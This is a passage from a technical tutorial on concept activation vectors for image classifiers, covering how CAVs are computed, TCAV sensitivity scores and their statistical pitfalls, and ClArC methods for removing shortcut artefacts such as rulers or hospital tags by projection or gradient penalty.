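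The lighting averages out over many images, so the difference of means gives (1, 0), the correct answer. For two bell-shaped clouds of points with the same covariance, the direction that separates them best is the inverse covariance matrix times the difference of means, a formula due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

This vector is proportional to (1, −0.8). The angle between it and the true shift is arctan(0.8), about 39 degrees, and their cosine similarity is 0.78.

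The negative entry has a sensible purpose. The second value carries no information about the concept, but it does indicate the lighting, so subtracting 0.8 of it from the first value removes much of the noise. With equally many images in each set, the two directions compare like this:

| Direction | Distance between mean scores | Standard deviation of scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), difference of means | 1 | 1 | 69% |
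| (1, −0.8), best separator | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |

The wrong direction has the higher accuracy, and testing on new images would not reveal the error, because their lighting varies in the same way. Accuracy measures only how well a direction detects the concept, which is a different problem from describing the concept's effect.

The error affects both testing and correction. Suppose the score for a class equals the second activation value. Adding the concept leaves that score unchanged, but a step along the filter CAV, (1, −0.8), lowers it. An engineer who used this CAV would conclude that the concept counts against the class, and fine-tuning would penalise the model's response to lighting.

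Unlike in this example, the covariance matrix of a real layer is unknown, and estimating the correlations among hundreds of thousands of values from 120 images is infeasible without heavy simplification. When Schmalwasser and colleagues applied Fisher's full formula to ResNet-50, it reached 72% accuracy on new images, against 89% for the difference of means. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Fisher's formula reached 89% and the difference of means 83%. So the difference of means is sometimes also the better classifier, even though it isn't optimized for classification.

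### Measuring alignment with the true direction

Researchers can find the true direction by adding the concept to images themselves, and then measure how far real CAVs stray from it. Dreyer and colleagues (2023) did this with three artefacts. They printed a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and hid a barely visible message in the least significant bits of skin images. For each image, they recorded how adding the artefact changed the activation. They defined the overall alignment of a CAV as its cosine similarity with the average of these changes.

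In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, pattern CAVs (which Dreyer and colleagues call signal CAVs) had overall alignments above 90%. CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression stayed below 60%, even after the researchers tuned the penalty strength for each. An alignment of 60% corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, and 90% to 26 degrees. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 gave similar results.

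The researchers also compared the CAV with the change in activation for each image and averaged the similarities. These averages were generally lower, partly because an artefact can have almost no effect on some images. A black timestamp on a dark background, for example, hardly changes the activation, so the direction of the change is mostly arbitrary. Pattern CAVs still often scored twice as high as the others.

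Pahde and colleagues (revised 2025) repeated the comparison in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They used skin images with timestamps, brightened X-rays, and FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds whose class depends on a single body part. As in the two-dimensional example, pattern CAVs aligned better with the true direction, here in every layer and on all three datasets, but SVM CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The researchers also examined the channels with the largest entries in each timestamp CAV. The pattern CAV's channels responded to the timestamp, while several of the SVM CAV's channels responded to other things.

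Heatmaps are a poor substitute for this test. Dreyer and colleagues drew heatmaps of the pixels that contribute most to an image's score along each method's CAV. The heatmaps highlighted the three inserted artefacts about equally well for every CAV, including those with alignments below 60%.

The design of these experiments somewhat favours the difference of means, because the "true direction" is itself an average difference in activations and a computer can insert a timestamp without changing the rest of the picture. In hand-collected sets, the images with and without the concept can differ in other ways too. Switching from an SVM to the difference of means removes one source of error, but it doesn't correct for a badly matched negative set.

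Schmalwasser and colleagues compared their vectors with SVM CAVs and found average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90. This suggests that the choice of method hardly matters, which seems to conflict with the alignment tests. The vectors were probably so similar because the textures and random photographs used to compute them differ in obvious ways, and because there were few images for the number of dimensions. An SVM bases its boundary only on the images nearest to it, called support vectors, but in such high-dimensional spaces most images are support vectors. In a check on seven networks, more than half of the concept images and more than three quarters of the random ones were support vectors. An SVM that uses nearly all the images will behave much like an average. A faint artefact in otherwise similar medical images is a harder case, and it is closer to what people want to correct.

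Filter CAVs are still better for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. Pahde and colleagues give the example of concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for each concept and then predict the class from those scores. Sensitivity tests and bias correction depend on the CAV's direction, and the evidence supports using the pattern CAV for them.

### Variation between runs, and computing time

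When the negative set consists of random photographs, each new draw gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) measure this variability by adding up the variances of the vector's entries over repeated draws. They show that this total falls as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images.

For the difference of means, the proof takes one line. The concept images stay the same, so only the mean of the random images varies, and the mean of *N* independent draws has a variance of

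tr(Σ₋) / *N*

where tr(Σ₋) is the sum of the variances of the activation values among random images.

Logistic regression is harder to analyze because no formula gives its solution. The fitted vector is the point where the gradient of the regression's objective equals zero. Wenkmann and Garreau write out this condition near the vector that the fit approaches as *N* grows. At that limit, the gradient is essentially a sum of *N* independent contributions, one per random image, so the central limit theorem applies and the average contribution has a variance proportional to 1/*N*. The curvature of the objective approaches a fixed matrix. Dividing the averaged gradient by this curvature gives the error in the vector, so the variance of the error is also proportional to 1/*N*.

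The growing imbalance between the sets makes the proof difficult. As random images come to outnumber concept images, for example by a million to 50, the regression's constant term drifts towards minus infinity to reflect how rare the concept has become, and the proof must account for how fluctuations in this term affect the vector. It also assumes that the random images surround the mean of the concept images, that extreme activations are rare, and that the fitted vector approaches a limit. The proof relies heavily on the last assumption, but the researchers checked it empirically.

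In their experiments, the number of random images, *N*, ranged from 10 to 300. In their fitted curves for three texture concepts in a middle layer of ResNet-50, the variance falls over this range by 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for a classifier trained with the SVM's loss. If variance were exactly proportional to 1/*N*, it would fall by 97%. The SVM result may partly reflect randomness in the fitting, to which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the low agreement between their own SVM runs.

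In the two-dimensional example, more images would only make an SVM converge more reliably on something close to (1, −0.8), the wrong direction.

The 1/*N* law also treats the concept images as given, although a different 50 photographs of old people would give a different vector. Schnoor and colleagues include this second source of variation. For *n* concept images and *N* negative images, the total variance of the pattern CAV is

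tr(Σ₊) / *n* + tr(Σ₋) / *N*

If both sets are equally spread out and *n* is 50, raising *N* from 50 to 500 cuts the variance by 45%. Raising *N* to 5,000 cuts the remaining variance by only 8%, because nearly all of it now comes from the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau likewise found that vectors became more stable as they added concept images. A few hundred random images are therefore enough for a typical concept set, and beyond that, adding concept images helps more.

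For bias mitigation, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as the computing budget allows. (TCAV scores behave differently, and for those they advise averaging over several smaller runs.) Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Schmalwasser and colleagues found their version of the difference of means 46.4 times as fast as an SVM on average, and up to 63.6 times as fast. Wenkmann and Garreau quote the average as a gain over logistic regression, but the comparison was with SVMs. These are the results for three of the networks, in the last layer before the output:

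| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values per image | 100,352 | 151,296 | 1,064,448 |
| Time, difference of means | 0.3 s | 1.0 s | 6.1 s |
| Time, SVM | 13.8 s | 50.5 s | 312.4 s |
| Accuracy, difference of means | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Accuracy, SVM | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Similarity between runs, difference of means | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Similarity between runs, SVM | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

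The last two rows give the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept computed with different random images. SVM vectors for one texture in ResNet-50 have an average similarity of 0.19, which corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, although they classify new images almost perfectly. For someone correcting a single shortcut, this instability is a much stronger reason to avoid SVMs than the 13 seconds saved by using the difference of means. Speed matters in large surveys, such as testing 48 textures against 100 random sets each. This requires 4,800 vectors, which in this layer would take about 18 hours with an SVM and 24 minutes with the difference of means.

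### Inconsistency across layers

Even a well-computed CAV applies to only one layer, and the CAV for the same concept in another layer may behave differently. Nicolson and colleagues studied this problem along with two others, entanglement between concepts and dependence on position. Much of their work uses Elements, a set of generated images of simple shapes in various colours and textures. They choose which shapes, colours and textures define each class, so they know which concepts an accurate network must use.

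They call two CAVs consistent if adding the first in its own layer has the same effect as adding the second further on. If *f* is the part of the network between the two layers, this means that

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

for every image. They prove that this can hold only if *f* is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats itself with every step of *v*₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. They then measured the gap between the two sides for "striped" in ResNet-50. The gap was smaller for the CAVs than for random vectors, so the two layers do represent something related. But it didn't close even when the researchers adjusted *v*₂ specifically to minimise it. They suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different components of a concept.

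Exact consistency is a strict requirement, and failing it matters only when tests in different layers lead to different conclusions. The tests usually agree, but not always. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the test in one layer indicated that the concept "cross" raised the class score, while the test in the next layer indicated that the concept lowered the score, even though the CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

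Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers conflict by scoring each pair of concept and class from 0 to 1. A pair scores 1 if the TCAV scores from all layers are above, or all are below, the score expected from random vectors, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. The layers split evenly for only 5.5% and 2.1% of pairs, respectively, but 23% and 14% of pairs scored 0.5 or less.

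Comparing the CAVs' accuracies doesn't resolve these disagreements between layers. In the melanoma network, the CAV for "ruler" suggested a positive influence on the malignant class in one layer and a negative influence in a later one, yet the two vectors' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers and drawing no firm conclusion where they conflict. An engineer who wants to correct the network must still choose a layer, and a concept whose effect changes sign between layers is a poor candidate for correction.

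### Entanglement with related concepts

A CAV can also respond to a second concept that the network represents in a similar direction. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version. In the third, it was close to the similarity between two CAVs for the same concept, so the CAVs barely distinguished "red" from "triangle".

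The second version shows how this can mislead. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, but "red" also received a high TCAV score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably wasn't using redness and that the score came from the overlap between the vectors. Perfect accuracy rules out any reliance on colour strong enough to cause mistakes on triangles of other colours, though colour could still have made a small contribution.

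Concepts that exclude each other also become entangled, but the similarity between their CAVs is negative. In Elements, where each shape has only one colour, the CAV for "red" had a negative similarity with those for "blue" and "green", so it means "red, and not blue or green".

Comparing the CAVs of related concepts exposes this overlap and also helps to expose a bad concept set. The overlap matters particularly for shortcuts. ColorMNIST resembles the third version of Elements because each colour occurs with exactly one digit. A network trained on it may represent "red" and "zero" in nearly the same direction. If it does, penalising the CAV for "red" would also discourage the network from recognising zeros. Better concept images can't fully solve this, because the network's own activations entangle the two concepts.

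### Dependence on position

A CAV can also come to mean "stripes on the left" when the engineer wanted "stripes". The map with which Nicolson and colleagues exposed the lopsided CAV for dark borders reveals this too. It gives the vector's length at each position across all channels:

*S*(*x*, *y*) = √(Σ_d *v*(*x*, *y*, *d*)²)

where *d* runs over the channels. Positions where *S* is close to zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity. When the concept appeared all over the image in the concept set, the average map was even. When the researchers placed red shapes only on the left, or greyed out parts of striped ImageNet photographs, the weight moved to the region where the concept was visible.

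They also trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and computed separate CAVs for stripes on each side. The left-hand CAV had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand CAV's score often didn't differ from those of random vectors. Comparing such a pair of CAVs can therefore show whether a network's output depends on where a concept appears. If a hospital's label always appears in the same corner of its X-rays, a CAV tied to that corner may even be preferable.

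Nicolson and colleagues found preliminary signs of position-dependent CAVs in transformers, but the map can't display them. The even maps were averages over many CAVs, and lopsidedness in individual vectors can cancel out. Since a correction normally uses a single vector, the engineer should inspect the map of that vector.

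## Testing a classifier with TCAV

A network can store information about a concept without using it. TCAV tests whether the network uses the concept for a particular class by combining the CAV with the gradient of the class's logit.

### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

Let *a* be an image's activation at the chosen layer, *v* the CAV scaled to length 1, and *z*(*a*) the class logit that the remaining layers compute from *a*. The concept sensitivity is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV:

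*S* = lim_{ε→0} [*z*(*a* + ε*v*) − *z*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*z*(*a*) · *v*

The middle expression describes the small step. Software computes the expression on the right by finding the logit's gradient once for each image and taking its dot product with the CAV. It can reuse the same gradients for any number of concepts in that layer.

Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score as the share of a class's images whose concept sensitivity is positive. Suppose ten images of zeros have these sensitivities to "red":

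0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, −0.8, −1.2

Eight of the ten are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that the concept raises the logit for almost every image, a score near 0 usually means that it lowers the logit, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent direction. The score counts only the signs. The average sensitivity here is −0.047, because the two negative values are much larger in magnitude than the positive ones. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include the magnitudes, but they chose the share of positive signs because it is easy to interpret.

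TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as not positive. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image on which the concept has no effect therefore lowers the score as much as one on which it has a strongly negative effect. If the logit didn't depend on the concept at all, the score could be 0 rather than the neutral 0.5.

Researchers compute the score over different sets of images. Kim and colleagues use all images of the class, while Pahde and colleagues use the images that contain the concept. If only the last four zeros in the example were red, the score would be 0.8 by the first definition and 0.5 by the second. The two can differ because the gradient depends on the image, and more redness may affect a red digit differently from a grey one. Every zero in the ColorMNIST training set is red, so both definitions give the same result. They generally give different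 results for a concept like old age, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which images were counted.

### Ruling out chance

A single TCAV score of 1 is weak evidence, because even a CAV computed from two sets of random photographs can have an extreme score. For example, if a layer is followed only by averaging and one linear layer, the logit has the same gradient for every image. Every image then has the same sensitivity, so the score is exactly 0 or 1 whatever vector the engineer tests.

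Kim and colleagues deal with this by recomputing the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images as the negative set each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores in every run, whereas scores for a meaningless one should scatter around 0.5. They check this with a two-sided t-test, which allows for concepts that lower the logit as well as concepts that raise it. If *s* runs have a mean score *m* and a standard deviation *d*, then

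*t* = (*m* − 0.5) / (*d*/√*s*)

Ten runs with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.15 give *t* = 2.5 and a *p*-value of about 0.03. If the true mean were 0.5, a result at least this far from it would occur about 3% of the time.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on how many tests the engineer runs. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of hypotheses. Kim and colleagues divide by two, which gives 0.025, so 3% is slightly too high. Someone testing ten colours against ten digits makes a hundred comparisons and needs a threshold of 0.0005. Without the correction, about five of the hundred would pass by chance even if the network ignored colour.

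In one layer of a widely used classifier, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra", but the "dotted" CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

A concept can still pass the test with a mean score barely different from neutral. With 500 runs and the same standard deviation, a mean of 0.52 gives *t* = 3.0 and passes easily. All the runs also share one concept set, so if the old people in it mostly wear glasses, the scores will be consistent and the test won't reveal the problem. Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with the average score of random CAVs in the same layer instead of assuming that this average is 0.5. This is a safer reference, but it doesn't reveal a flawed concept set either.

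### Relative TCAV

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs, and both may score highly for the same class. To separate them, Kim and colleagues compute a relative CAV, using one concept's images as the concept set and the other's as the negative set. The score then shows whether moving from black hair towards brown hair raises the class's logit.

With the difference of means, the relative CAV is μ_brown − μ_black. This equals the brown-hair vector minus the black-hair vector if both use the same random negatives, because the random images' mean cancels. Before any scaling to unit length, the sensitivities subtract in the same way:

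*S*_relative = *S*_brown − *S*_black

If brown hair has a sensitivity of −0.1 and black hair −0.5, the relative sensitivity is +0.4. A relative score therefore only ranks the two concepts. It can be high for a concept that lowers the class logit, as long as the alternative lowers it more.

### How a poor vector reverses the result

In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding the concept shifted the activation by (1, 0), while the direction that best separated the two image sets was (1, −0.8). Now suppose that the gradient of a class logit is (0.5, 1). Adding the concept really does raise this logit, but the two directions give opposite answers:

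| Direction | Unit vector | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| True concept shift | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Best separator | (0.78, −0.62) | 0.39 − 0.62 = −0.23 |

If all the images in the class have roughly this gradient, the TCAV score is 1 with the true direction and 0 with the separating direction. The significance test would not detect this error, because every new batch of random images contains the same kind of lighting noise. Every run therefore gives a similar tilted vector, and the scores are consistently wrong.

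Pahde and colleagues simulated this in two dimensions with a classifier that ignored the concept. Its sensitivity along the pattern CAV stayed at zero however they rotated the noise, but its sensitivity along the filter CAV from a support vector machine (SVM) depended on the angle of the noise.

The next test used computer-generated birds whose class depends on a single body part, such as the wing. An accurate network has to use that part, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while filter CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. Maps of where the sensitivity came from in the image may explain the difference. For some birds defined by their wings, the filter CAV picked up more negative sensitivity elsewhere in the image than positive sensitivity on the wing.

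In ResNet-18, every type of CAV reached the maximum on Pahde and colleagues' measure, the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, even though the maps showed that the vectors located the parts poorly. This may be an artefact of the network's design. Only averaging and a linear layer follow ResNet-18's last block, so any vector at that block's output would have a TCAV score of 0 or 1, both of which are the maximum distance from 0.5.

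### What Kim and colleagues found in 2018

The strongest early evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues could estimate what their networks relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, such as "cab" under a cab. They trained four networks, each with a different probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. To find out which, they tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it must have been using the object.

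They then computed one CAV for the object and another for the caption. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the object had a higher TCAV score than the caption in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the object's TCAV score both rose as the captions became less reliable. The scores therefore followed the networks' behaviour, but the comparison covers only four networks, and accuracy without captions only indirectly measures how much a network relied on captions.

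Kim and colleagues also tested heatmaps on the networks trained with entirely reliable and entirely random captions. They recruited 50 people through an online work platform. Each participant completed six tasks about one network, one for each combination of three classes and two heatmap methods. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were. Participants correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

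This is a poor result for heatmaps, because a caption occupies its own strip of the picture and should be an easy case for them. But the study didn't show participants TCAV scores, so it doesn't measure how well people would have understood them. Readers can misinterpret a number too, although one number per concept is easier to compare than two regions of a heatmap.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to two widely used classifiers, testing all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception V3. Neither network had been trained to label any of the tested concepts. Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The same tests revealed the associations of "female" with aprons and of one racial category with ping-pong balls. The racial concept had more influence in layers closer to the output, while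 textures such as stripes already had an influence in earlier layers.

The scores were relative, so the apron result means that moving towards the images labelled "female" raised the logit more than moving towards the alternative. This is good evidence that the networks had learned a social pattern from their training photographs. It doesn't measure how often the networks mislabel a man in an apron. Measuring that requires counting errors for each group.

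In the last case, the network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can destroy sight, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a higher grade. The network often graded grade 1 eyes as 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The researchers had no way to do this, but later work on concept-based correction attempts it.

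The aneurysm score for grade 1 doesn't by itself explain the grading errors. Raising the logit for grade 1 makes grade 1 more likely, so aneurysms can cause a mistaken grade 2 only if they raise the logit for grade 2 even more. A TCAV score for one class doesn't show whether they do. A concept could even raise every logit by the same amount, which would give every class a score of 1 without changing any prediction. To explain why a classifier confuses two classes, an engineer should therefore measure how sensitive the difference between their logits is to the concept.

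### Why more random images may not steady the score

TCAV scores vary from run to run because each run uses different random images. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reaches different conclusions about the same network. Using more random images often reduces this variation only up to a point. The variances of the CAV and of each image's concept sensitivity fall in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. But when Wenkmann and Garreau measured the variance of the TCAV score itself, in many settings it fell at first and then levelled off. They found this with images, text and tables, and with several ways of computing the CAV.

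They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. In the ten zeros above, the images with sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.01 are borderline. A tiny change in the CAV can make both sensitivities negative, which lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6.

A simple model, which Schnoor and colleagues use, makes this precise. Suppose an image's measured sensitivity varies around its true value μ with a standard deviation of σ/√*N*. The probability that it comes out positive is then Φ(√*N* μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ set to 1, three images behave as follows:

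| Images used for the CAV | True sensitivity 0.3 | True sensitivity 0.01 | True sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 53% | 50% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 57% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 84% | 50% |

If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its measured sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many random images the engineer adds. If the true sensitivity is close to zero, the sign eventually becomes stable, but only with far more random images than usual. Testing more images of the class doesn't average out the problem, because they all share one CAV, and borderline images with similar gradients change sign together.

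Averaging TCAV scores over several runs makes the result more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images into varying numbers of subsets, computed a CAV and a score from each, and averaged the scores. The variance of the average fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs. For an image whose sensitivity to the concept is equally likely to be positive or negative in each run, the variance is 0.25 for a single run and 0.0125 for the average of 20. They therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of random images each, the opposite of their advice for obtaining a stable CAV to correct a network.

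Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the images into smaller batches makes the CAVs noisier. Images with a weak but real sensitivity then also change sign sometimes, which pulls the average towards 0.5. In the model above, an image with a true sensitivity of 0.1 is almost certain to come out positive when the CAV is trained on 2,000 images, but comes out positive only 84% of the time when it is trained on a batch of 100.

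Their alternative, α-TCAV, computes one CAV from all the images and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a value between 0 and 1. For an image with sensitivity *S*, this value is Φ(*S*/τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and τ is the standard deviation of the image's sensitivity due to the choice of images used to compute the CAV. The value is close to 1 when *S* is far above zero, close to 0 when it is far below, and about a half when it is near zero. Under the model's assumptions, it equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A flatter curve reproduces the average of several runs with no more variance.

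They tested both versions on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and between 40 and 400 images per CAV, redrawing the images 250 times. The ordinary single-run score always varied the most, and the flatter version of α-TCAV varied the least. But the ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the choice of score matters mainly for concepts near the neutral value. The significance test requires repeated runs anyway, so an engineer can report their average, which is better than relying on a single run, however large.

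### What a score cannot show

A TCAV score doesn't measure the size of an effect. If all ten zeros had a sensitivity of 0.001, the score would be 1, the same as if they all had a sensitivity of 5. α-TCAV doesn't solve this, because it compares the sensitivity with the sampling noise. As the number of images grows, the noise shrinks, and even a trivial sensitivity counts fully toward the score. Reporting the average sensitivity alongside the score helps, especially if the values for random CAVs of the same length are included for comparison. But the derivative describes only the effect of a very small step, and a real change in the photograph may have a different effect.

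A neutral score doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept. Positive and negative effects can cancel out across a class, and a weak CAV can miss an effect that a better one would find. In the melanoma network that Nicolson and colleagues studied, the scores for dark corners, dark borders and rulers were often not significant. After they improved the CAVs by randomly flipping the concept images, the scores became significant in more layers, with weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

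A TCAV score measures how a network responds to a concept, not what the concept causes in the world. If rulers raise the logit for melanoma, this may be because doctors more often measure the moles that worry them. Likewise, a score for "old age" or "female" shows how the network responds to certain images, not how age or sex affects people.

The most serious limit for anyone looking for shortcuts is that a score can't separate a concept from others that accompany it in the concept images. In the simplified model of a CAV as a sum of feature vectors, the sensitivity is a sum too:

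*S* = Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) (∇*z* · *dᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are again the shares of the concept set and the negative set that show feature *i*, and *dᵢ* is that feature's vector. If most photographs with a ruler show melanomas and most photographs without one don't, the melanoma term can make the score for "ruler" high even if rulers don't affect the network's output.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed that TCAV can rate a concept as important even when the network never learned it. They trained a network on skin photographs with no visible microscope lens. They then tested it on sets of images in which they had added a lens mostly to melanomas, so that the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. To compare concepts, they converted each TCAV score to |score − 0.5|/0.5, which is 0 for a neutral score and 1 for either extreme. The lens's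 importance remained high with both filter and pattern CAVs, and it changed from one image set to the next although the network stayed the same.

A second test used a network that had learned to rely on the lens, and a timestamp that again appeared in none of the training images. The researchers added the timestamp mostly to photographs with a lens. They divided the total importance among nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, so an equal share would be 5.6%. The timestamp received about 9% with pattern CAVs, while its share with filter CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11% across similar image sets. A better way of computing the vector therefore doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts. TCAV also showed only slight and inconsistent differences between a network that used the lens as a shortcut and one that didn't, which is the comparison that matters most in practice.

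A fair objection is that the concept sets were badly matched, since taking both from melanomas alone would remove the melanoma term from the sum. One can also object that the correct importance needn't be exactly zero, because a network may respond to an object it has never seen, but that doesn't explain why the importance changed when only the test images did.

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts and the class together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer each of them explains, and assigns any variation that several share to the strongest. In the same two tests, it gave the lens and the timestamp less than 1% in the layers where the researchers compared the methods. But it needs a few hundred images labelled for every concept, and assigning shared variation to the strongest concept is a convention. When two concepts always occur together,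 as colour and digit do in the ColorMNIST training set, no analysis of those images alone can determine which one the network uses.

TCAV scores can be statistically significant and plausible even when they come from a CAV that has to be discarded. Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma network had high scores for irregular features of moles, in agreement with medical knowledge, across several layers and with either negative set. But the researchers had to discard the CAVs for medical features that produced these scores. A reader who saw only the scores would have believed that the network used the same features as a dermatologist.

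A high score is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the images or the training data. Rane and colleagues did this for a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans, after ICON had suggested that it was using sex as a shortcut. When they retrained the network on data in which sex was no longer correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

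## Correcting a trained model by projection or by a gradient penalty

Once a test suggests that a network responds to an unwanted concept, usually an artefact such as a watermark, a ruler or a hospital tag, engineers can use the CAV from that test to correct the network. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) includes three methods for this. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) and augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) change the activations so that images no longer differ in how much of the concept they contain. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) trains the later layers not to respond to the concept, without changing the activations.

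### Giving every image the same amount of the concept

P-ClArC adds a step after the layer that supplied the CAV. Let *a* be an image's activation, *v* the CAV scaled to length 1, and *z* the mean activation of clean images, meaning those without the artefact. The new activation is

*a*′ = *a* − [*v* · (*a* − *z*)] *v*

Suppose that *a* = (3, 4), *v* = (1, 0) and *z* = (1, 5).

1. The difference *a* − *z* is (2, −1).
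2. Its dot product with *v* is 2, so the image has 2 units more of the concept than the average clean image.
3. Subtracting 2*v* from the activation gives (3, 4) − (2, 0) = (1, 4).

The first value now equals the clean average, and the second hasn't changed. The 5 in the clean mean has no effect, because the projection uses only the mean's position along *v*. An image with activation (0, 4) would also become (1, 4), so the projection adds some of the concept to images that have less of it than the clean average.

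P-ClArC needs no retraining. If the next layer is linear, with weights *w* and constant *b*, the engineer can build the projection into it. Anders and colleagues show that the new weights are *w* − (*w*·*v*)*v* and the new constant is *b* + (*w*·*v*)(*v*·*z*). For example, with weights (2, 1) and no constant, the activation (3, 4) scores 10, and the projected activation (1, 4) scores 6. The corrected layer has weights (0, 1) and constant 2, so it gives the original activation (3, 4) a score of 4 + 2 = 6.

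The method assumes that the network represents all other concepts at right angles to *v*, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If it held, clean images would all have about the same position along *v*, and the projection would hardly change them.

A-ClArC uses the same formula, but *z* is the mean activation of images with the artefact. If that mean is (6, 2), the activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 4). A network that treats the artefact as a sign of melanoma would diagnose melanoma far too often, so the engineer has to retrain the later layers. During retraining, the artefact appears with every class, so it no longer helps to predict the label. In Anders and colleagues' algorithm, the engineer sets the share of images that receive the artefact, and the program picks them at random.

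Anders and colleagues argue that adding an artefact, as A-ClArC does, is easier to model than removing one, since an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it. Another option is to delete every image with the artefact and retrain, but this also discards whatever else the network could learn from those images. The weakness of A-ClArC is that its training does not penalise a remaining response to the concept, so the network may unlearn the concept only partly.

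### Penalising the response itself

Dreyer and colleagues designed RR-ClArC to reduce the response directly. They fine-tune the network with the loss

*L* = *L*_class + λ (∇*z*(*a*) · *v*)²

where *L*_class is the ordinary classification loss, *z*(*a*) is now a class logit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the concept sensitivity that TCAV uses. If the gradient is (0.5, 1) and the CAV is (1, 0), the sensitivity is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25λ. Squaring matters because a penalty on the sensitivity itself would keep rewarding lower values, and the network would go from favouring the concept to counting it as evidence against the class. The squared penalty is smallest at zero.

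Each training step computes this sensitivity, adds λ times its square to the loss, and then updates the weights of the later layers.

The layers up to the one that supplied the CAV have to stay frozen. Otherwise, they could start to represent the artefact along (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the penalty on (1, 0) would fall to zero while the network continued to use the artefact. The same layers have to stay frozen in A-ClArC and in any fine-tuning that follows P-ClArC. Freezing limits the correction, because the later layers can only make better use of features that the earlier ones already compute. Dreyer and colleagues note that a further round of fine-tuning could unfreeze all the layers, but would need clean data.

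If only one linear layer follows, the gradient is its weight vector, and a very strong penalty makes *w*·*v* zero, as P-ClArC does. But fine-tuning also lets the other weights adjust to the concept's removal. With several later layers, the penalty guarantees less than the projection, because it flattens the logit around the training images, but the logit may still change further along the CAV. Anders and colleagues had already raised a related doubt about earlier methods that penalise explanations. Other researchers had shown that a network can be altered to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions, so a low penalty doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the feature.

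### Correcting one class or all of them

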